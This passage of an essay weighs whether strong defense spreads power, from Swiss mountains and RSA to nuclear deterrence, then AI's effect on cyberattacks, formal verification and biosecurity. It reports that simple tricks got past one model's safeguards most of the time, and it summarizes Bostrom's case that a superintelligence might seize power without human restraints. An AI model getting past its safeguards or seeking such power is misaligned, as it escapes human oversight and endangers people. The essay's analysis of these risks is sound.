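Ordinary soldiers did have some power, because their commanders couldn't fight without them. In 1917, men in about half the divisions of the French army refused to join further attacks, although most were willing to keep holding their trenches. Their new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some of the leaders shot, but also put off large offensives and gave the men better food and more leave. He would not have had to make these concessions to an army of obedient machines.

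### Codes that anyone could use

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Governments and banks could afford this, but most people couldn't. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid sharing a secret key, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it.

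RSA, a system that three researchers at MIT invented the next year, shows how this works. Suppose Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and the number 3 as her public key, and uses the two primes to work out her private key, 7. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

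An eavesdropper can easily factor 33 into its two primes and work out Alice's private key, but real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to recover them from their product with an ordinary computer. Doubling the length of a key from 1,024 to 2,048 binary digits makes unlocking a message about eight times as much work and, by standard estimates, makes breaking the key about four billion times as hard. Few physical defenses have had such an advantage. But that advantage depends on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so engineers are replacing it with other methods.

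Governments tried to keep this protection from spreading. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a license to export it. After Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, federal investigators spent three years considering whether to prosecute him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally send abroad. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and a researcher found a way to use the chip without giving officials access.

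By 2000 the United States had dropped most of its export restrictions on encryption. They were hard to enforce because encryption takes little computation, but law and values also helped end them. Businesses wanted secure online payments, and programmers could argue in court that publishing code was a form of free speech. In a dictatorship, people with the same program might have gone to prison for using it.

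Attackers found ways around the encryption. They trick people into revealing passwords, or break into a phone and read the messages after the phone has decrypted them. The Israeli company NSO Group has sold governments a program called Pegasus that breaks into phones this way, and investigators have found it on the phones of journalists and human rights activists. So a dissident may use the same encryption as a government minister but be much less able to protect the phone. Still, Buterin points out in *My techno-optimism* that most cryptocurrency had remained safe for over a decade, even though security experts consider the general state of computer security terrible and anyone who could break into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars.

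Most people also rely on a large company to encrypt their messages. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on strong encryption for more than a billion users, few of whom had to do anything or understand it. This largely solved the problem of getting people to adopt better security, but left one company in control of the software. Defense can even increase concentration. Buterin observes that the need to block spam has made it very hard to start a new email service, so a few large providers dominate.

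### How far down protection reaches

Strong defense spread power in these cases only as far as the smallest group that could afford to defend itself.

| Defense | Smallest group that could use it | People it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss mountains and pikes | A valley community | The inhabitants of subject lands |
| Southeast Asian hills | A family willing to move | Captives of other hill groups |
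| Castles | A lord | The lord's peasants |
| Angled fortresses | A rich city or state | Poorer states, and towns under a hostile garrison |
| Trenches | An industrial state | Belgians under occupation |
| Public-key cryptography | A person with a computer | People whose devices or passwords attackers obtained |

Strong defense did little to improve relations within a group, and could make them worse by protecting the person in charge. Members did better when they could leave, as in the hills; when their rulers needed their cooperation, as in the French army; or when a court or an election gave them some say. Most of these safeguards did not come from the defensive technology. This weakens the case that security could make good values unnecessary, because someone still has to want the courts and elections to work.

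A defensive advantage can also be temporary. The Swiss mountains didn't stop the French in 1798, and roads and aircraft eventually opened up the Southeast Asian hills. People who had relied on terrain alone were then left with little protection.

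## Periods when attack had the advantage

Roads and aircraft opened up the Southeast Asian hills over decades, but attackers elsewhere have gained an advantage within a few years. Some of them conquered everyone they could reach, while others held back out of fear, for profit, or because they thought attacking was wrong. Supporters of distributed security expect anyone with unmatched power to be dangerous, and these cases help test that expectation.

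### Mongol horsemen

In 1206 Genghis Khan united the herding peoples of Mongolia, who numbered perhaps a million. Northern China alone had around 50 million people, yet by 1279 his descendants ruled all of China, Persia and much of Russia.

Nearly every Mongol man was a mounted archer who had practiced since childhood. Each took several horses on campaign so that he always had a fresh one. Mongol horsemen could shoot at foot soldiers from a distance, ride off before anyone reached them, and return the next day. Chinese and Persian engineers helped them capture walled cities.

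A horse and a bow were cheap weapons by Quigley's standard, but only on the steppe, where almost every herder owned both. A Chinese farmer had no pasture for horses and no time for years of practice. Steppe peoples had used these weapons for centuries, often against one another, but the weapons became far more dangerous once a single ruler commanded so many archers.

Cities that surrendered promptly usually paid tribute and survived, while those that resisted could lose most of their people, as Merv did in 1221. Profit was probably the strongest restraint on killing. According to the official Chinese history of the period, some advisers suggested around 1230 that Genghis's successor, Ögedei, clear the farmers out of northern China and turn their fields into pasture. Another adviser, Yelü Chucai, offered to tax the farmers instead and promised 500,000 ounces of silver and 80,000 bolts of silk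 a year, plus grain. Ögedei let him try and was delighted with the revenue. The farmers survived because their taxes were worth more to the khan than pasture, and people would lose this kind of protection if machines could make better use of the same land.

The Mongols stopped expanding partly because some of their enemies could fight the same way. In 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt, whose cavalry came largely from the steppe, defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut in Palestine. That year two of Genghis Khan's grandsons went to war over the succession, and the empire broke up into rival states.

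### French guns in Italy

Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 to claim the kingdom of Naples. He brought bronze cannon that fired iron balls and were light enough for horses to pull along with the army. The castle of Monte San Giovanni had reportedly once held out for seven years. The French broke into it in eight hours and killed most of the people inside, which encouraged other towns to surrender.

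Charles entered Naples in February 1495 but couldn't keep it. Within weeks Venice, Milan, the pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor had formed a league against him, partly because his quick success frightened them. He had to fight his way home that summer, and the troops he left behind lost the kingdom the next year. Only a few rulers could afford many siege guns, but there were enough of them to stop any one from dominating the rest. Ordinary Italians gained little from this balance, because the great powers kept fighting in Italy, on and off, until 1559.

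The guns may also have mattered less than people thought at the time. Most rulers along Charles's route let him pass, and Piero de' Medici of Florence handed over several fortresses without a fight. Defenders adapted quickly. In 1500 the people of Pisa held off a French and Florentine army from behind an earth bank, an early step toward the angled fortresses of the sixteenth century.

### Muskets in New Zealand

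Māori tribes fought hand to hand, with weapons of wood and stone, until European traders brought them muskets. The first few muskets made little difference. According to Te Ara's *The musket-wars period*, the Ngāpuhi tribe took some to a battle at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808 and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons but planned a good ambush.

Ngāpuhi lived in the far north, where contact with Europeans was greatest, and by about 1818 they had far more muskets than their rivals. Their chief Hongi Hika brought back hundreds more from overseas in 1821. Keane writes in *Musket wars* that they defeated five other tribes over the next six years. He estimates that all the wars of this period directly or indirectly killed up to 20,000 people, out of a total population that NZHistory puts at perhaps 100,000.

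Early success helped pay for more weapons. Around 1820 one musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. Ngāpuhi made their captives produce goods to trade for muskets, which they used to take more captives. The other tribes had to buy muskets too or risk destruction. The national museum, Te Papa, describes an arms race that lasted until almost all the tribes had muskets, followed by uneasy truces around 1830.

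Several other things changed as muskets spread, so the return of peace is not clear evidence that spreading a weapon restores it. The tribes rebuilt their fortified villages to protect people from gunfire, which weakened the attackers' advantage. Their warriors were also farmers, who struggled to keep fighting on this scale while growing enough to pay for guns. Hongi died in 1828, and Christian missionaries gained influence over the following years. The historian Angela Ballara thinks the tribes would have fought even without muskets, because they were settling disputes according to their own customs. If she is right, muskets made the wars deadlier but did not cause them, and the spread of muskets may not have ended them either.

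The spread of muskets also did not protect people who had none. In 1835 two tribes from the mainland invaded the Chatham Islands, about 500 miles to the east. About 1,700 Moriori lived there, and their people had for centuries followed a law against killing. They met to discuss whether to fight and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed more than 200 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 were alive. The Moriori had kept peace among themselves through shared values, but this did not protect them from people who did not hold those values.

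### Omdurman

On September 2, 1898, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the forces of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, outside his capital at Omdurman. Kitchener had 25,800 British and Egyptian troops against perhaps 50,000 Sudanese, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*. But he had 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns, including those on his river steamers, while most of the Sudanese carried spears, swords or old rifles. The British artillery opened fire when the first charge was 3,000 yards away, according to HistoryNet, and the machine guns then shot down the leading ranks.

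EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* reports about 10,000 Sudanese casualties, against 48 dead and 434 wounded on Kitchener's side, a ratio of about 21 to one. Kitchener's officers counted more than 10,000 Sudanese bodies, so the ratio of deaths was probably over 200 to one. This is very close to a power asymmetry, since Kitchener destroyed an army twice the size of his own with few losses.

Moral objections restrained the victors only slightly. Some of Kitchener's troops killed wounded men on the battlefield, and he ordered the destruction of the tomb of the Mahdi, who had founded the Sudanese state. Winston Churchill, who took part in the battle, criticized such conduct in a book the next year. Britain then ruled Sudan, nominally in partnership with Egypt, until 1956.

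Fear was a much stronger restraint. About two weeks after the battle, Kitchener took gunboats up the Nile to Fashoda, where the French officer Jean-Baptiste Marchand and about 130 men had raised the French flag. Marchand's party was far weaker than the Khalifa's army, and Kitchener could easily have killed them all. But an attack might have started a war with France, so he talked politely with Marchand and left the dispute to their governments.

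### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, argues that a four-year lead in such weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, based on a chapter by Bostrom, says that the mathematician John von Neumann favored a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported the idea at times. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to put atomic weapons under an international agency. Stalin refused because he expected America's allies to outvote him.

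One explanation for American restraint is that the country had very few bombs.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the army's air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives a later estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bombs, and a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. In a practice attack soon afterward, half the simulated bombs would have missed their targets by almost two miles or more.

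The Soviet army was a further deterrent. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western countries could gather only about ten in Europe. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun the continent in around six months, and an atomic attack might not have stopped them. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 military study which concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but might make its people more determined to fight. The projected death toll was about 2.7 million, roughly a tenth of Soviet deaths in the Second World War.

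So the United States could have used its unmatched weapon to do terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but it would probably still have lost Western Europe, at least for a time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the United States kept an enormous lead after its monopoly ended. It had about 300 bombs in 1950, when the Soviet Union had perhaps five, and over 2,000 in 1955, when the Soviets had about 200. A government determined to rule the world could have built bombs faster and attacked as soon as it had enough.

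Politics made such an attack difficult. Gentile shows that several senior officers and the secretary of the navy favored a preventive war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the White House a proposal for striking first. But nobody could say exactly what would justify an attack, and many Americans believed their country should never start a war. When the head of the Air War College recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force removed him from his post. Some hawks also preferred to wait. A contributor to the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII* cites the political scientist George Quester, who noted that the people who most feared Soviet intentions were especially reluctant to threaten war early. They thought Stalin might accept the loss of a few cities, so they wanted a larger arsenal first.

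The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that President Truman detested nuclear weapons and that this is a major reason nobody has used them in war since 1945. Ross (2026) summarizes the evidence in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*. Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base, and the bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, citing the horror of killing so many people. For years afterward he resisted the military's efforts to take custody of the bombs.

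However, in 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and told his defense secretary that he would use them if necessary. His revulsion at the bomb probably made him much slower to use it, but he didn't rule it out. He wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", but Gentile warns that Truman was partly reading later ideas about deterrence back into those years.

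The American nuclear monopoly didn't make Stalin obedient. In 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, although he had no atomic bomb. But he let American and British planes supply the city, and he ended the blockade in 1949 instead of starting a war. He seems to have become more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

All this is weak evidence that a party with truly unmatched power would hold back, because the United States would have suffered heavy losses if it had attacked. It does show that a monopoly on one weapon is not enough to rule the world, and that leaders' values can matter when an attack is possible but would badly hurt the attacker.

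Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might lack several of the restraints on the Americans. A country will rarely bet all its territory on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt much more than doubling its land would help. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might value the second trillion as much as the first, and would then take the bet at anything better than even odds. It would also have no generals, voters or allies who might turn against it. And if it could disarm its rivals without killing anyone, even a government that shared Truman's horror of mass killing might let it.

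### Peace through fear of retaliation

Once the Soviet Union had many nuclear bombs, neither it nor the United States could protect its cities. By the 1960s a missile could travel between the two countries in about half an hour, and a single warhead could destroy a city. Each side relied instead on being able to hit back after a surprise attack, so it kept many of its weapons in submarines or hardened underground silos.

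It is very hard to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once. Suppose a country has 200 missiles, and a surprise attack destroys each one with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. On average ten survive. The chance that none survives is

0.95<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.0035 percent

or about one in 28,000. An attacker that is extremely good at destroying missiles therefore still expects to lose several cities. The calculation fails if one flaw affects all the missiles, for example if the attacker can cut off the orders to fire.

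In these conditions, better defense could make war more likely. A missile shield that couldn't stop a rival's 200 missiles might stop the ten that survived a surprise attack, so the rival would have reason to see the shield as preparation for striking first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile defense sites each. We can't assume that every defense makes the world safer.

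Fear of retaliation probably helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, but it did not protect people in other countries. Wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, in which one or both took part, killed millions. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons. The two powers' wariness of provoking each other may not fully explain why neither used its nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, and moral and political objections to using them on a much weaker country probably contributed.

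The peace also depended on luck and on individuals. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

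The absence of nuclear war since 1949 doesn't show that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for the 77 years to 2026 would be 0.99<sup>77</sup>, or about 46 percent. A similar standoff over AI would probably produce false alarms, as the nuclear one did.

### Can cheap weapons protect the weak?

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from deterrence. They generalize from the peasant whose gun could kill a knight, and argue that the strong treat the weak decently only when the weak can hurt them. They think being productive isn't enough, because the owner of a diamond mine can keep the fortune his slaves produce. Defensive technology isn't enough either, in their view, because tyrants can also use it to protect themselves, as lords used castles. This preference for cheap weapons over better defenses is nearly the opposite of Buterin's program.

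Ethiopia's experience gives this argument some support. Emperor Menelik II spent years buying modern rifles, many of them from Italy. When an Italian army of fewer than 20,000 men invaded, he met it at Adwa in 1896 with around 100,000 and routed it. The Sudanese, who fought at Omdurman two years later with much worse weapons, lost their independence. Ethiopia kept its independence until 1936, when Italy conquered it with the help of aircraft and poison gas. Orwell allowed for this when he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

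China is a harder case for the argument. The Chinese discovered gunpowder in the ninth century, and a peasant rebel founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, yet China remained a monarchy until 1912. Rebels who overthrew one emperor generally installed another. Democracy may instead have developed because industry made ordinary people's skills and cooperation more valuable to their rulers. Both explanations may be partly right, since a mass army needs people who can work as well as fight. Neither gives much reason to expect that people would keep their influence if machines did the work and the fighting.

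North Korea shows most clearly that a threat can protect a state without protecting its people. In 1994 the United States was planning to bomb the country's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. President Kim Young-sam of South Korea pleaded with President Clinton not to, because he expected a war to kill countless people (Park and Kidron, 2026, *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*). North Korea's ordinary artillery could already hit Seoul, so it did not yet need a nuclear weapon to pose this threat. Park and Kidron contrast South Korea with Israel, which was willing to accept the consequences of attacking the nuclear programs of Iraq, Syria and Iran. They consider a preemptive strike on North Korea "hardly thinkable" now, because it would almost certainly bring a nuclear response.

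Nuclear weapons have not made North Koreans freer. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that the government held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps. Foreign governments that might want to help those prisoners have to fear a nuclear war. North Korea called its nuclear status "irreversible" in June 2026, according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).

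Even the rulers' own safety depends on no one ever carrying out the threat by mistake. American policy is that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, doubts that the United States could do this reliably. The United States struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, and many senior officials died, but the government survived. American intelligence about North Korea's leaders is unlikely ever to be as good as it was about Iran's. Bennett also points out that a 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear launch if an enemy endangers the country's command system. That would leave an officer like Petrov less room to decide that a warning was wrong.

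## Whether AI now favors attackers or defenders

AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders differs from field to field and is less settled than that of nuclear weapons, which have favored attackers for more than half a century. AI already helps people break into software and repair it. It may also help them cause or stop a plague, carry out or resist a drone attack, and mislead or inform voters. The evidence is plentiful for software but much thinner for biology, where an attack could kill far more people.

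### Finding flaws in software

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It initially gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

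OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and suggested fixes to its maker, Mozilla, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). It also reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework.

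We can't tell from these totals how many flaws are left, but comparing two independent searches would help. If each finds 1,000 flaws and 100 of these are the same, then each probably finds about a tenth of the total, which would be around 10,000. If 900 are the same, the total is probably only about 1,100. People had already searched Firefox with AI in the spring, so the 81 new flaws suggest that the earlier searches missed a lot.

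Models seem to be worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested two leading models on repairing six serious, complicated flaws. The researchers counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few repairs passed. Some covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

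Six hard cases don't show how well models handle ordinary flaws, and newer models have since appeared. Results were better in an earlier contest, the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defense research agency DARPA. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43. Planted flaws may well be easier to repair than those in the later study.

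### Getting the repairs to users

A security fix protects people only once they install it. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it in its attacks on Firefox. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The resulting web page could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they didn't click on anything.

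Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome but never broke into it. They warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed, and they make no claim about whether AI favors attackers overall.

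Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose fixes become public at random times during the week, and an attacker needs two days to turn one into an attack. About five in seven fixes would then leave users exposed before the next update. With daily updates, no fix would leave users exposed, as long as they installed each update at once.

Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours to build, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

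Most organizations update far more slowly than browsers do, because they have to test each fix for side effects and often shut systems down to install it. Axios notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched. Digital Today reports that attackers recently used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in under ten hours. Neither case is evidence that the attackers used AI, but a hospital that updates its systems once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

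Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organizations might one day use AI agents to repair purchased software without waiting for the seller. Until AI repairs are more reliable, though, a hospital that did this could easily break its own equipment. The law also limits defenders. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, while an attacker can use any machine it breaks into.

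### Proving that a program cannot crash

Defenders could avoid much of this race by proving that their software doesn't have certain flaws. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. These tests can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude instead wrote proofs that the test programs would finish normally on every input up to a set size, and a separate program checked the proofs. They cover 123 software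 libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and repaired some of them before completing the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The effort differs greatly from seL4's 20 person-years, but the two projects also proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its designers specified, which is much harder to prove than that a program never crashes. The new proofs cover only 239 places where a test sends data into a library, not the rest of the library's code. They also assume inputs under 64 megabytes, a program that does one thing at a time, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, a type that few personal computers use.

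A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as a bank's website that lets customers see one another's accounts. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Ruling them out by proof requires first writing down exactly what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing this specification has become the hard part now that AI can write the proofs.

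Two later projects address some of these limits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 chips, which are far more common. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that code from the messaging app Signal has several important security properties, including that a thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which describe the chip and what the code should do.

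Signal is widely used, so this result is probably the best evidence that proof can become an ordinary defense. A proof still wouldn't stop spyware like Pegasus, which reads messages on the phone itself.

### Breaking encryption keys

AI has also helped people break encryption keys, though only short ones. Researchers compete to factor a published list of large numbers like those in RSA keys. The record had stood at 829 binary digits since 2020, but it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 binary digits with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude.

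The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and used otherwise idle machines. They found no new weakness in RSA, so the record mainly shows that AI can supply engineering skill that used to be scarce. Weis said many organizations with large collections of these chips could now break 1,024-digit keys. Breaking one takes about 30 times as much work as the new record, by the usual formula.

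Defenders can easily respond by using longer keys. Most websites already use 2,048-bit keys, and the extra length adds far more protection than the attackers' gains take away. People with old equipment that is hard to update are most at risk.

### How long defenders have

When a company gives defenders its best model first, the head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with an average of four months in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for somewhat older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

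Tests may give only a rough idea of how much time there is. In a joint British and American test described by NIST, the US standards agency, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 might be useless to an attacker who needs to complete the whole attack, but as good as the leading models for one who needs help with only the early steps.

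The head start has already ended for some skills. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, released less than five months after Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the experiments on Firefox also met no refusals.

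Before publishing its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot would not want to remove. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the missing material back in.

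A six-month head start may be plenty for a browser that updates every week, but it is very short for a power station with twenty-year-old control equipment. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because they can fix bugs before releasing new code, but thinks attackers could gain in the short term. The simple model of software flaws predicts the same pattern. For now, AI probably favors defenders who can fix and update their software within days, and attackers against almost everyone else.

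### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

An attacker who wants to use a virus has to make it in a laboratory, where advice may be less useful than experience. Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Both groups were given harmless tasks that require skills relevant to making a virus.

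Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

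The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Newer ones are much better at long software tasks, but we can't infer from this how well they would teach someone hands-on laboratory work. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the best models of late 2026. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need help only with planning.

Developers have become more cautious. Anthropic has two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden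 jump in ability before it happened.

These ratings are consistent with the trial, because a company may apply a threshold as a precaution when it can't rule out that a model would help, while the trial tried to measure how much older models actually helped. Together they suggest that laboratory work still held novices back in 2025, and that nobody knows how much longer it will.

### Mirror bacteria

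Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, but they are among the most worrying organisms scientists might someday build. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, with proteins built from left-handed parts and DNA twisting in one direction. In mirror bacteria, all of this would be reversed. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such bacteria might be able to infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of the immune response, which works largely by recognizing molecular shapes. The viruses and other natural predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognize them either.

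The warning is more credible because some of its authors had been working toward mirror cells. They thought building one would take at least a decade and a lot of money, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Skeptics question whether mirror bacteria could find enough food or compete with natural ones outside a laboratory, which nobody could safely test by releasing some.

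If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would be a good candidate for the kind of invention Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes. People could shelter indoors behind air filters, which remove mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones, but crops and wild animals could not. Vaccines and antibiotics might help some people, though perhaps not quickly enough. The best protection is that few laboratories could build mirror bacteria and almost none would gain much from it. AI could weaken that protection by making the work cheaper and less dependent on rare expertise. It seems very hard to protect everyone after a release, so limiting who can do the work is clearly better here than relying on distributed security.

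### Screening, clean air and early warning

Most pandemic threats would be more ordinary than mirror bacteria, and defenses against them are more promising. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

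This resembles finding and fixing a software flaw, and it went well. But even perfect screening protects people only if every supplier uses it, and in the MIT study that Amodei cites, almost none of the suppliers stopped the dangerous order.

Cleaning the air doesn't require identifying the pathogen first. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues found that ultraviolet lamps of a type thought to be safe around people reduced airborne bacteria by more than 98 percent. Reducing infections in real buildings is harder. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested a different ultraviolet system in the shared areas of Australian care homes. On their main measure, the rate of respiratory infections did not fall significantly, though the total number fell modestly.

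One likely reason is that people also infect one another in places without lamps. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others, and lamps prevent 90 percent of infections in the rooms that have them. If half of all infections would happen in those rooms, each patient still infects

3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.65

others, and the outbreak grows. If 80 percent would happen there, the number is 0.84 and the outbreak dies out. So clean air could stop an epidemic without reaching every room, but it would have to reach most of the places where people catch the disease.

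Early detection gives more time to respond. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected gives about 20 days' more warning than one that detects it at one in 100. Health officials have set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But at that growth rate, infections would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to spread from one person to the whole world's population. A vaccine would therefore come too late unless clean air, masks and isolation slowed the disease first.

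### Drones

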